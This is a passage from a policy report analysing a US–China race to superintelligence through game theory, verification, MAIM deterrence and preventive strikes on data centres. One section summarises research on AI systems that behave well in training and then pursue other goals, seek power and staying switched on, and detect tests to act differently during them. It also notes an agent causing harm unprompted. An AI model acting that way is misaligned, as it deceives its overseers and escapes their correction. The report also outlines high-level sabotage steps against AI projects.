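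They also assume both governments see the risks the same way, but one unconvinced government is enough to start the race. If one thinks the shared cost is 10 and the other thinks it is 20, the first accelerates, and the second then has to choose between 50 and 38.

A single choice is unrealistic because governments can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. Suppose each country stays at the baseline until it sees the other accelerate, and then accelerates for good. With a shared cost of 10, and ignoring any profits made along the way, a country that accelerates first gains 2 if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI doesn't arrive, the rival accelerates too, and both countries expect to end up 10 worse off than if they had stayed at the baseline. Accelerating first is worthwhile only if AGI has more than an 83% chance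 of arriving in that round.

A round is in effect the time it takes a rival to notice and respond. So if monitoring is quick compared with AI progress, states can keep holding back even when racing is very tempting. Monitoring might not be quick enough in a sudden takeoff.

### Three games with the same prize

In an example with invented numbers, winning is worth 10, losing −10, and mutual restraint 0. A catastrophe is worth −100 to each state, and nobody wins. Without a catastrophe, a state that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. Unlike in RAND's model, the risk of catastrophe can increase when the second state joins the race.

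Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a state, losing is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to both states. If one state races alone with a 5% risk of catastrophe, it expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, while the state left behind expects −0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = −14.5. If both race with a 10% risk and are equally likely to win, the expected gain from winning and loss from losing cancel out, and each expects −0.10 × 100 = −10.

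| Risk if both race | Risk if one races | Racing alone | Left behind | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 5% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −20 | Chicken |
| 20% | 12% | −3.2 | −20.8 | −20 | Stag hunt |

In the prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't prevent a race, because even a state certain that its rival was holding back would get 4.5 from racing and 0 from holding back. Monitoring helps only if a state caught racing is penalized. If inspectors detect half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 9 to outweigh the gain from racing alone.

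Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each state wants to race if the other doesn't, but does better to give way if the other is certain to race, since a payoff of −14.5 is better than −20. The advantage goes to whichever state first convinces the other that it can't stop, perhaps by spending so much that it could not afford to, though both might try this at once. Monitoring without penalties could do harm, because a state that sees its rival holding back learns that it is safe to race.

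In the stag hunt, each state prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, so both need reassurance but no threat of a penalty. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will too.

Two thresholds determine which game the states are playing. Racing is worthwhile for a state that races alone if the risk of catastrophe is below about 9%, and for a state whose rival is already racing if joining adds less than about nine percentage points to the risk. Two people who agree on the value of winning can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one thinks the risk is 5% and the other thinks it is 12%, and nobody can measure the risk that precisely.

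Supporters of racing are right, though, that a larger prize justifies more risk. If winning were worth 50 and losing were worth −50, all three rows would be prisoner's dilemmas.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions that make racing attractive also make it self-defeating. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. On these assumptions, a state would have to overcome three dangers to benefit from winning: war, loss of control over the superintelligence, and the concentration of power at home.

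War is a danger because a state that expects a rival's superintelligence project to leave it at the rival's mercy has a reason to attack or sabotage the project first. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons it might not do so. The threatened state might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat it. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely when it needs enormous data centres. Or the threatened state might expect to win, in which case the race is close and neither side has time to spare for safety.

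Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects a superintelligence to give a decisive advantage should also see a greater danger of its developers losing control of it, though they don't estimate how likely that is. A system that could defeat every army on earth would threaten its own makers if it stopped obeying them. It would also probably have to improve very quickly, so a safety method that worked on one version might fail on the next before anyone could replace the method. A race makes this worse by moving researchers from safety to capabilities.

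A superintelligence could harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards an AI system for doing what its trainers want but reveals little about why the system does it. A system could behave well in training and pursue some other goal afterwards. Power, money and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so it might seek all three. Developers can't rely on tests to reveal the problem, because the best models can often detect a test and sometimes behave differently during it.

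In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such an AI would not necessarily be superintelligent or escape control. The attack on Hugging Face shows that capable agents can do serious harm without being told to, but it is weak evidence of how often a superintelligence would do so.

A leader could gain a decisive advantage slowly if secrecy or export controls let it pull away over several years. It would then have more time to find and fix its mistakes than if progress were rapid.

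The last danger is that the winning state's own system of government would not survive the victory. This is a problem for Americans who want to race to protect democracy. Whoever controlled a superintelligence that could defeat foreign armies, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, could also use it to defeat everyone at home. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence would have to refuse some of its operators' orders, as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. A rushed, secret project would leave the public out of deciding which orders the superintelligence should refuse.

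The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years without a coup, but atomic bombs are of little use for running a country. AI could replace the soldiers, police officers and officials whose cooperation a would-be dictator normally needs. Going slowly would give legislators and courts more time to set limits, but it would not be enough to prevent a coup, since a careful or international project could also leave a few people in charge.

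The danger to democracy also gives China less reason to hold back than its rival. China's leaders have no democracy to lose, although they might fear that an opponent within the Party would get control of the system.

### Three versions of the case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Rendall and colleagues reach much the same conclusion as Katzke and Futerman by different routes.

| | Katzke and Futerman | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Rendall and colleagues |
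|---|---|---|---|
| Would the winner gain a decisive advantage? | They assume so for the sake of argument | They assume so at first, then question it | They treat it as possible |
| Main dangers | War, loss of control, concentration of power | Five kinds of catastrophe, and less time for safety research | Being overtaken, war, loss of control |
| Preferred policy | A treaty on superintelligence, with verification | Many kinds of cooperation, and possibly deterrence | Safety research, shared with rivals, and avoiding a race with China |

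The three papers offer less independent support than they seem to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote two of them, one with Rendall, and both papers draw on Katzke and Futerman.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the broadest case against racing. They worry about a takeover by AI, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that together cause a collapse, and people gradually handing power to AI because each company or state has to keep up with its competitors. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its makers intend would directly remove only the danger of a takeover. The other dangers also require laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build however clever the AI is.

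They show the effect of their arguments with a set of payoffs. They start from a prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing, where mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone is worth 4, being left behind is worth 0, and a race between both is worth 2. They then make three changes:

1. The danger of catastrophe lowers the value of a race between both states from 2 to 1.
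2. Doubts about whether the winner would really dominate lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3.
3. The benefits of cooperation raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

The result is a stag hunt. They caution that only the order of the numbers matters, but that order shows a weakness in the argument. After the first change, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, so their discussion of catastrophe hasn't yet given either state a reason to stop racing. After the second, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, but racing is still the safer choice because the rival might race. Only the third change makes mutual restraint better than racing alone, and it assumes that cooperation would work well, which supporters of racing doubt.

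A stronger version would also lower the payoff of racing alone to reflect the danger of catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues do this, and in the worked illustration this change turns the game from chicken into a stag hunt. If racing alone is dangerous enough, a state should hold back when its rival does, even if cooperation brings no further benefits.

Rendall and colleagues point out that the state that starts a race might lose it, a possibility the other papers mostly leave out. If China is not yet trying to build superintelligence first, an American sprint could persuade it to begin, and the United States would then face a serious competitor it had helped to create. This is a good reason not to provoke a race, but it offers no guidance to a government that thinks China has already started.

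### If the rival will race anyway

The usual reply is that restraint by one side only hands victory to the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. In their payoffs, it should race too, because racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0. In a game of chicken, it should give way. The answer depends on how much danger a second racer would add, which is hard to know. Two projects might create twice as many chances for an accident, but the second might add little danger if the first was already going as fast as it could.

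Katzke and Futerman admit that a state can have a selfish reason to build superintelligence even if it might kill everyone. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the United States. A government that considers domination as bad as extinction will go ahead because that is the smaller risk, though it could be a terrible choice for humanity as a whole.

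The example leaves out the other dangers the paper describes. If building superintelligence also carried a more than 10% chance of an equally bad war or coup, a government that cared only about its own survival would do better to hold back.

The case for racing also assumes that China's decision is fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no state is certain to race and that each state's choice influences its rival's. When one state races, its rival concludes that it must race too to protect itself, and that mutual restraint was never possible.

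This influence can make restraint the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first row of the worked illustration, the rival might have a 60% chance of holding back if the first state does, but only a 10% chance if the first state races. Restraint would then be worth 0.4 × −14.5 = −5.8 to the first state, and racing would be worth 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × −10 ≈ −8.6. If the rival had a 60% chance of holding back in either case, racing would be worth −1.3 and would be the better choice.

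Supporters of racing need to show not just that China might race, but that American restraint would make little difference to whether it did. Opponents need to show that restraint would make a large difference. Neither side has good evidence, because Beijing's aims are hard to read and the United States has never offered such restraint.

### Using a lead to buy time

Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence could be dangerous but still argues for racing. He says a state with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of that lead by slowing down at the critical moment to make its systems safe, which a state in a close race can't do. He adds that the leading state could also negotiate safety rules from a position of strength.

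Two of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's points support his case, although they don't accept the conclusion. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to control them, because results from weaker ones don't always carry over. Capable models could also do some of the safety research. If so, slowing down early might waste time that would be more useful later.

But racing also shortens the useful period. If it doubles the pace of progress, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before a more powerful one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that much safety research consists of tests that warn when a system is becoming dangerous. Such a warning is of little use to a developer that would fall too far behind if it stopped.

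A leader can spend on safety only the part of its lead that it doesn't think it needs to keep. A leader that is 12 months ahead and thinks it needs a three-month lead to be secure can spend nine months on safety. If it is seven months ahead, the average American lead since 2023 by Epoch's estimate, it can spend four. If the necessary work takes two years, neither lead is enough. A leader that believes a few months could be decisive will also find it harder to give any of them up.

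Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan is politically feasible. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then either persuade China to accept its rules or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The US government would also have to want strict safety rules at that point, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

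Other things being equal, a lead is still better for safety than a tie. A government that wants a lead for this reason could say in advance what would make it slow down, and for how long. Otherwise nobody can tell whether it plans to give up some of its lead for safety or keep it.

### Whether states could check an agreement

Many supporters of racing would prefer mutual restraint but think that China would cheat. Katzke and Futerman reply that verification would not have to be perfect. They assign each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it is left behind. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same.

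That low threshold depends on how bad it is to be left behind. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a state concerned with survival would regard being at an enemy's mercy as the worst possible outcome. Suppose losing the stag hunt in the worked illustration is as bad as a catastrophe, at −100. The game is still a stag hunt, but a state now needs to be at least 93% confident that its rival will hold back before doing the same, up from 20%. An agreement might still be possible, but it would need much better verification than their paper suggests.

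Inspections also reveal secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is why arms control is rare. A state has to show enough to prove it is complying, but not so much that its rival learns how to attack it. This is easier if the banned activity looks different from ordinary activities and takes place away from them. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need the largest data centres and could stay separate from the computers that run military AI.

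This looks less convincing now that AI agents do a growing share of AI research. A data centre where agents design the next model may look the same from the outside as one that serves customers. Inspectors would need to know what the computers were doing, which is what companies most want to hide. Anthropic let METR in but still redacted much of its evidence, and the United States and China would be much less willing to open their laboratories to each other.

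Verification will probably also get harder over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, as well as Rendall and colleagues, expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build very capable systems without giant data centres. A treaty that relied on counting chips might work for some years and then fail. Those years could still be valuable if governments used them to make AI safer.

In a 2016 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the danger increased as teams learned more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. Inspectors might therefore do better to report whether a state is complying than how advanced its AI is.

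Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want penalties as well as inspections, but they acknowledge that few concrete proposals exist for penalties strong enough to deter a major power. Economic sanctions are the obvious candidate, but a state might accept years of them if the prize were permanent dominance.

Some cooperation doesn't require verification. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety methods is less straightforward, because a method that makes a system obey its owner also makes it more useful as a weapon. But a government could share methods for detecting dangerous behaviour without revealing much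 else.

### Games with human players

Real people don't always play as game theory predicts. When Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, they had an economist and a mathematician play it 100 times. Because the players knew when the game would end, in theory each should betray the other in the last round, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. But both players cooperated in 60 of the 100 rounds. That is encouraging, though they were playing only for small change.

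Intelligence Rising is a more elaborate exercise about AI itself. Players take the roles of governments and AI companies, decide what to develop and how to treat one another, and respond to events, while facilitators work out the consequences. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described patterns that facilitators had noticed in 43 games over four years. Players often negotiated international agreements but found them hard to maintain.

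Katzke and Futerman cite the games as evidence that racing leads to war, because states that were falling behind regularly entered direct military conflict. The organisers explain, however, that these states were likely to feel justified in attacking if no treaty was already in place to protect their independence once somebody deployed the most powerful AI. A leader that could credibly promise to leave other states alone might therefore reduce the risk of war.

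The games are weak evidence about what governments would do. The designers decided in advance that AI could transform the world within the game, and the facilitators judged how well attacks and safety measures worked. A player who starts a war in the final hour doesn't have to live with the result. The published patterns come mainly from the facilitators' experience rather than a controlled experiment, so it is hard to separate the players' choices from the organisers' expectations.

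Researchers could learn more by running the same game many times and changing one rule. They might give the leader a short lead in some games and a long one in others, or allow inspections in only half of them, and count how often the players raced. Former American and Chinese officials would be better players than students or AI enthusiasts, though they too would know it was a game.

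## Whether rivals would allow one state to pull ahead

In game models of racing, a state can usually either race or hold back. A state that is losing could also attack the leader's AI programme before the leader finishes. If its government believes superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, attacking may look better than coming second.

### The logic of preventive attack

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later, and a pre-emptive attack when it thinks the rival is about to strike. Writers on AI often use the terms interchangeably, although many lawyers accept pre-emption against an imminent attack as self-defence and few accept preventive war.

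Bargaining may fail to prevent such an attack because, however generous the leader's terms, nobody can hold it to them once it has overwhelming power. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China has this weakness. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence was for peaceful use.

Suppose a government sees a 30% chance that its rival will come to dominate it, and values that outcome at −100. The expected value of waiting is −30. An attack would have an 80% chance of stopping the rival, but would bring retaliation and lost trade, which the government values at −20. The expected value of attacking is −20 − 0.2 × 30 = −26, so the government attacks. If the attack had only a 50% chance of working, its expected value would be −35, and the government would wait.

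The 30% in this calculation is only the government's estimate. A government that wrongly expects to be dominated has the same reason to attack as one that is right, and if the attack succeeds, it may never learn that it was wrong. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants discussed what to do if China reached AGI before an American company. Their views on first-mover advantage affected how seriously they took options that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

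For now, neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to fear a decisive defeat strongly enough to act on that fear. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which no moment of defeat is approaching.

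Hendrycks and colleagues point to two nuclear precedents. In the 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, was willing to contemplate war against the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme. These cases show that serious people find the logic of preventive attack persuasive, but the United States didn't attack either country. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the three targets had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

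### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed turning this danger into a form of deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would expect its rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance, and so would not make one.

"Superintelligence Strategy" gives two reasons why rivals might sabotage the leading state's AI projects. The leader might keep control of a superintelligence and use it against them, or it might lose control and endanger everyone. The paper's main target for deterrence is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's research, in which AI assists people.

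Sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and where.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders tamper with training data, model weights or chip factories, so that the finished model disappoints. Training runs often go wrong anyway, which helps to hide the interference.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** The attacker disables a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station.
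4. **Physical attacks.** The attacker bombs the data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is already the default, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and states have strong reasons to do it. But they want governments to make it more stable. Under their proposals, each side would know that the other is ready to sabotage a threatening project, and both would understand the steps of escalation, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, develop better cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, build large data centres far from cities, and use inspections to tell dangerous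 projects from ordinary AI services.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return, but the two concepts work quite differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch | A large data centre is easy to see, but the work inside it is not |
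| Red line | A nuclear attack | Automated AI research, or another bid for dominance |
| Speed | Leaders may have minutes to respond | Rivals may have anything from days to years |
| Attribution | A missile's path usually shows who fired it | Sabotage may be anonymous or look like an accident |
| Survival of the target | Enough weapons must survive an attack to retaliate | The AI project must be unable to survive one |

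The most important difference between mutual assured destruction (MAD) and mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is that MAIM requires the rival's AI project to stay easy to destroy and relies on a threat to strike first. MAD is stable when both sides' weapons are hard to destroy, because then neither gains by striking first. Mazarr says MAIM inverts the logic that kept the nuclear peace.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They say that critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation, and that it only has to keep the peace for some years, until states can agree on something they can verify. This is a fair answer to people who reject MAIM just because it is unlike MAD, but it also means that decades without nuclear war are not evidence that MAIM would work. The comparison with Iran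 isn't reassuring either, since the United States was at war with Iran less than six months after Hendrycks and Khoja made it.

### Knowing when to act

Later the same month, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published RAND's critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubted that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold added that a sudden jump in capability could catch states off guard.

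Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal would at least add inspections. Poor visibility is dangerous either way, but a mistaken estimate does more harm when states have a policy of attacking based on such estimates. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for the company's speedup, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. The objection holds unless states agree to inspections that reveal much more than either side has so far been willing to show.

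The critics at RAND also saw no obvious threshold at which to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named one. If a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state is building the next generation of AIs by itself, they write, "disruption would clearly be warranted". They add that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

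They are right that some vagueness can help, since a rival that doesn't know exactly where the line is may keep well away from it. But AI can take over research gradually, as Claude seems to be doing at Anthropic, and that is harder to detect than a national blackout. A rival would have to decide whether to attack when AI led 50%, 90% or 100% of the research, probably without knowing the real figure. An attack at 50% would look like aggression, and one at 100% might come too late. Each small step beyond the line would also be a poor reason for war. The reply weakens the objection about thresholds but doesn't fully answer it.

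David Abecassis, another critic, argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, which is "plenty of time". But months may not be enough if capability grows as it does in Eth and Davidson's model. If capability first doubles in one month and *r*, the return to research, is 1.2, a rival that took three months to notice the automated research, confirm it and agree on a response would face AI about ten times as capable as when the research began. A rival that took six months would face AI about 600 times as capable.

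They also suggest that inspections could support an earlier red line with a wider margin of safety. That would help if states agreed on the line in time. But an earlier line would also forbid activities that look less dangerous, so attacking a state that crossed it would be harder to justify.

### Whether sabotage would stop the project

According to Mazarr's summary of the RAND critique, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think a saboteur would need to do much less. The most advanced AI depends on a few enormous data centres that are hard to bury because they give off so much heat. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

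Computing power is becoming concentrated in some places. The Modern War Institute at West Point lists an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana among the American projects under development. Eleven gigawatts is about the output of 11 large nuclear reactors. Interrupting a training run at a site like that would be much easier than destroying a country's whole AI industry, so RAND's objection about the number of targets is only partly right.

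Sabotage may interrupt an AI project only temporarily, because developers can keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere and resume training from the latest copy on other chips. Covert sabotage also leaves the attacker unsure whether it has worked, since a disappointing model could result from sabotage, bad luck or a decision to keep the good one secret. Sabotage could delay a determined superpower, but stopping it for good would probably require repeated attacks.

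To keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting them in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. But companies have other good reasons to improve their security, such as keeping thieves and terrorists away from dangerous models, and the same improvements would keep out foreign saboteurs.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Perhaps the sharpest objection, from Rehman and his co-authors, is that a state that stops its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to finish first. Abecassis makes a similar point. A state that did finish might then be able to prevent the attack.

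Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals would aim their threats at especially risky methods, such as automated research. A state could keep the rest of its AI by giving up those methods, and would risk losing it by continuing.

Suppose ordinary AI is worth 40 to a state and superintelligence is worth 100. Suppose also that a state racing to build superintelligence has a 30% chance of escaping sabotage, and that sabotage would destroy all its AI. The expected value of racing is then 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the state does better to accept the limit and keep its 40. It would race only if its chance of escaping were above 40%.

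If sabotage ended only the automated research, however, a state caught racing would still have its ordinary AI. Racing would then be worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58, minus the money wasted. To deter racing, the threat therefore has to cover more than the forbidden project, and a broader threat is more likely to start a war. RAND's objection therefore still holds, but more narrowly.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful even if a state raced. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Both could happen, but a government may refuse inspections because it fears espionage, so refusal does not prove that it wants to dominate other states.

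### Whether it makes war more likely

Rehman and colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia and misreads what it sees. They also call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments recognise the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

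A state could reasonably see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its own survival. But the rival would probably regard the project as defensive, and no court or inspector could settle the disagreement in time. Hendrycks and Khoja go too far in calling escalation "unavoidable" among rational states that don't cooperate. In the calculation at the start of this section, a rational government waits if its attack has only an even chance of working.

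The policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise three further objections, and Hendrycks and Khoja answer them with mixed success:

- **Leads are short.** America and China are probably only months apart, so neither may be able to gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one. Whether it would depends on the speed of takeoff and on how quickly followers can copy, and this exchange settles neither.
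- **Governments lack foresight.** They may not see the danger in time to consider aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks anyway. This is convincing for the first steps of sabotage, but it doesn't show that a president would bomb a data centre.
- **The victim may not know who attacked.** Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage stops a project whoever did it. But a victim that blamed the wrong country might retaliate against it. It might also mistake a runaway AI agent for a foreign attack, which is one use for the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026.

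MAIM works only if takeoff speed falls within a fairly narrow range. Progress must be fast enough for states to fear that a rival will pull decisively ahead, but slow enough for them to notice and act. If superintelligence arrives in days, sabotage comes too late. If it takes decades, no single moment justifies an attack, and the main risk is that a government mistakenly believes one does.

### Living with a rival's lead

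Two of the critics at RAND later developed alternatives. Under Mazarr's, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind, and protect its society against AI-enabled attacks. It would hide, disperse and defend its data centres, which is nearly the opposite of keeping them vulnerable.

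Mazarr expects a gradual transition, in which superintelligence emerges through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, and discoveries still take years to test and manufacture. On this view, neither side will face a sudden, complete defeat, and governments should worry more about a series of smaller dangers, such as engineered diseases, attacks on infrastructure and AI that escapes control. He concedes that crossing a single profound threshold could change his conclusion. His plan would then have some "shock absorbers", but a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when it mattered most.

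Karl Mueller's alternative is the AGI Rideout strategy, which he and David Frelinger published in April 2026. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding, so that leaders don't have to launch their missiles at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller drew inspiration from the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. They want the United States to avoid disaster and keep as many options open as it can, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

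The strategy addresses the danger that states expect an overwhelming first-mover advantage, so it doesn't depend on proof that the advantage is real. If the United States could survive a Chinese lead, it would have less reason to bomb China's data centres. China would have less to gain by rushing if it knew that its lead wouldn't let it disarm the United States. China could also adopt the strategy, since secure missile submarines and offline command systems protect whichever country is behind.

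Frelinger and Mueller intend Rideout to work whatever course AGI takes, but it fits a gradual transition better. The United States would need time to develop countermeasures to weapons that China's AI had helped invent. In a sudden transition, the country would depend almost entirely on protections already in place. If those failed against a superintelligence, the strategy would offer no way to recover. Even so, a mistake under Rideout would usually waste money, while a mistaken attack on a nuclear power could start a war.

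### Planning for strikes on data centres

Jacob Stokes takes the possibility of an attack more seriously. In his August 2026 report for CNAS, he recommends that officials hold an exercise to work out when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. He also wants the US government to track how close others are to AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he told an online audience that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should examine such scenarios, and that the government should work out what intelligence it would need to justify them.

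Stokes is asking the government to study an attack on Chinese data centers. He is not recommending one, though planning can make an option seem more normal. The headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* makes his proposal sound like a call for war, but the article quotes him describing missiles and bombs as the final option and the one with the greatest risk of escalation. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

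States have shown that they are willing to attack data centres. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) recounts that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. American and Israeli forces then bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. The Intercept (2026) describes the Iranian strikes as the first deliberate military attack on private data centres. Those strikes caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, which shows that cheap weapons can damage data centres. But a war was already under way, the Amazon sites provided ordinary cloud services, and neither side was trying to prevent AGI. Bombing data centres in China could start a war with a nuclear power.

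Stokes's report also gives two reasons for caution. He warns that AGI might emerge without a distinct or observable moment, in which case nobody could tell when to strike. He also says that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and military power, and might fail. Both points fit a gradual transition, while a last-moment strike to stop China assumes a sudden one. An exercise could still be useful if it made officials say what evidence they would need and what they would do without it. They might well conclude that no strike was worth the risk.

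People in China have already taken the discussion as a threat. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, likened talk of using force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and warned that Stokes's ideas could become official policy. The newspaper had its own reasons to present the report in the worst light, but Chinese officials may also wonder whether a study by former American officials reflects current officials' plans.

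An American exercise should also consider a preventive attack by China. The state that is behind has the stronger reason to launch one, and on most measures that is China. If Chinese leaders came to believe that an American company was about to gain a decisive advantage, data centres in places like Texas would be at risk.
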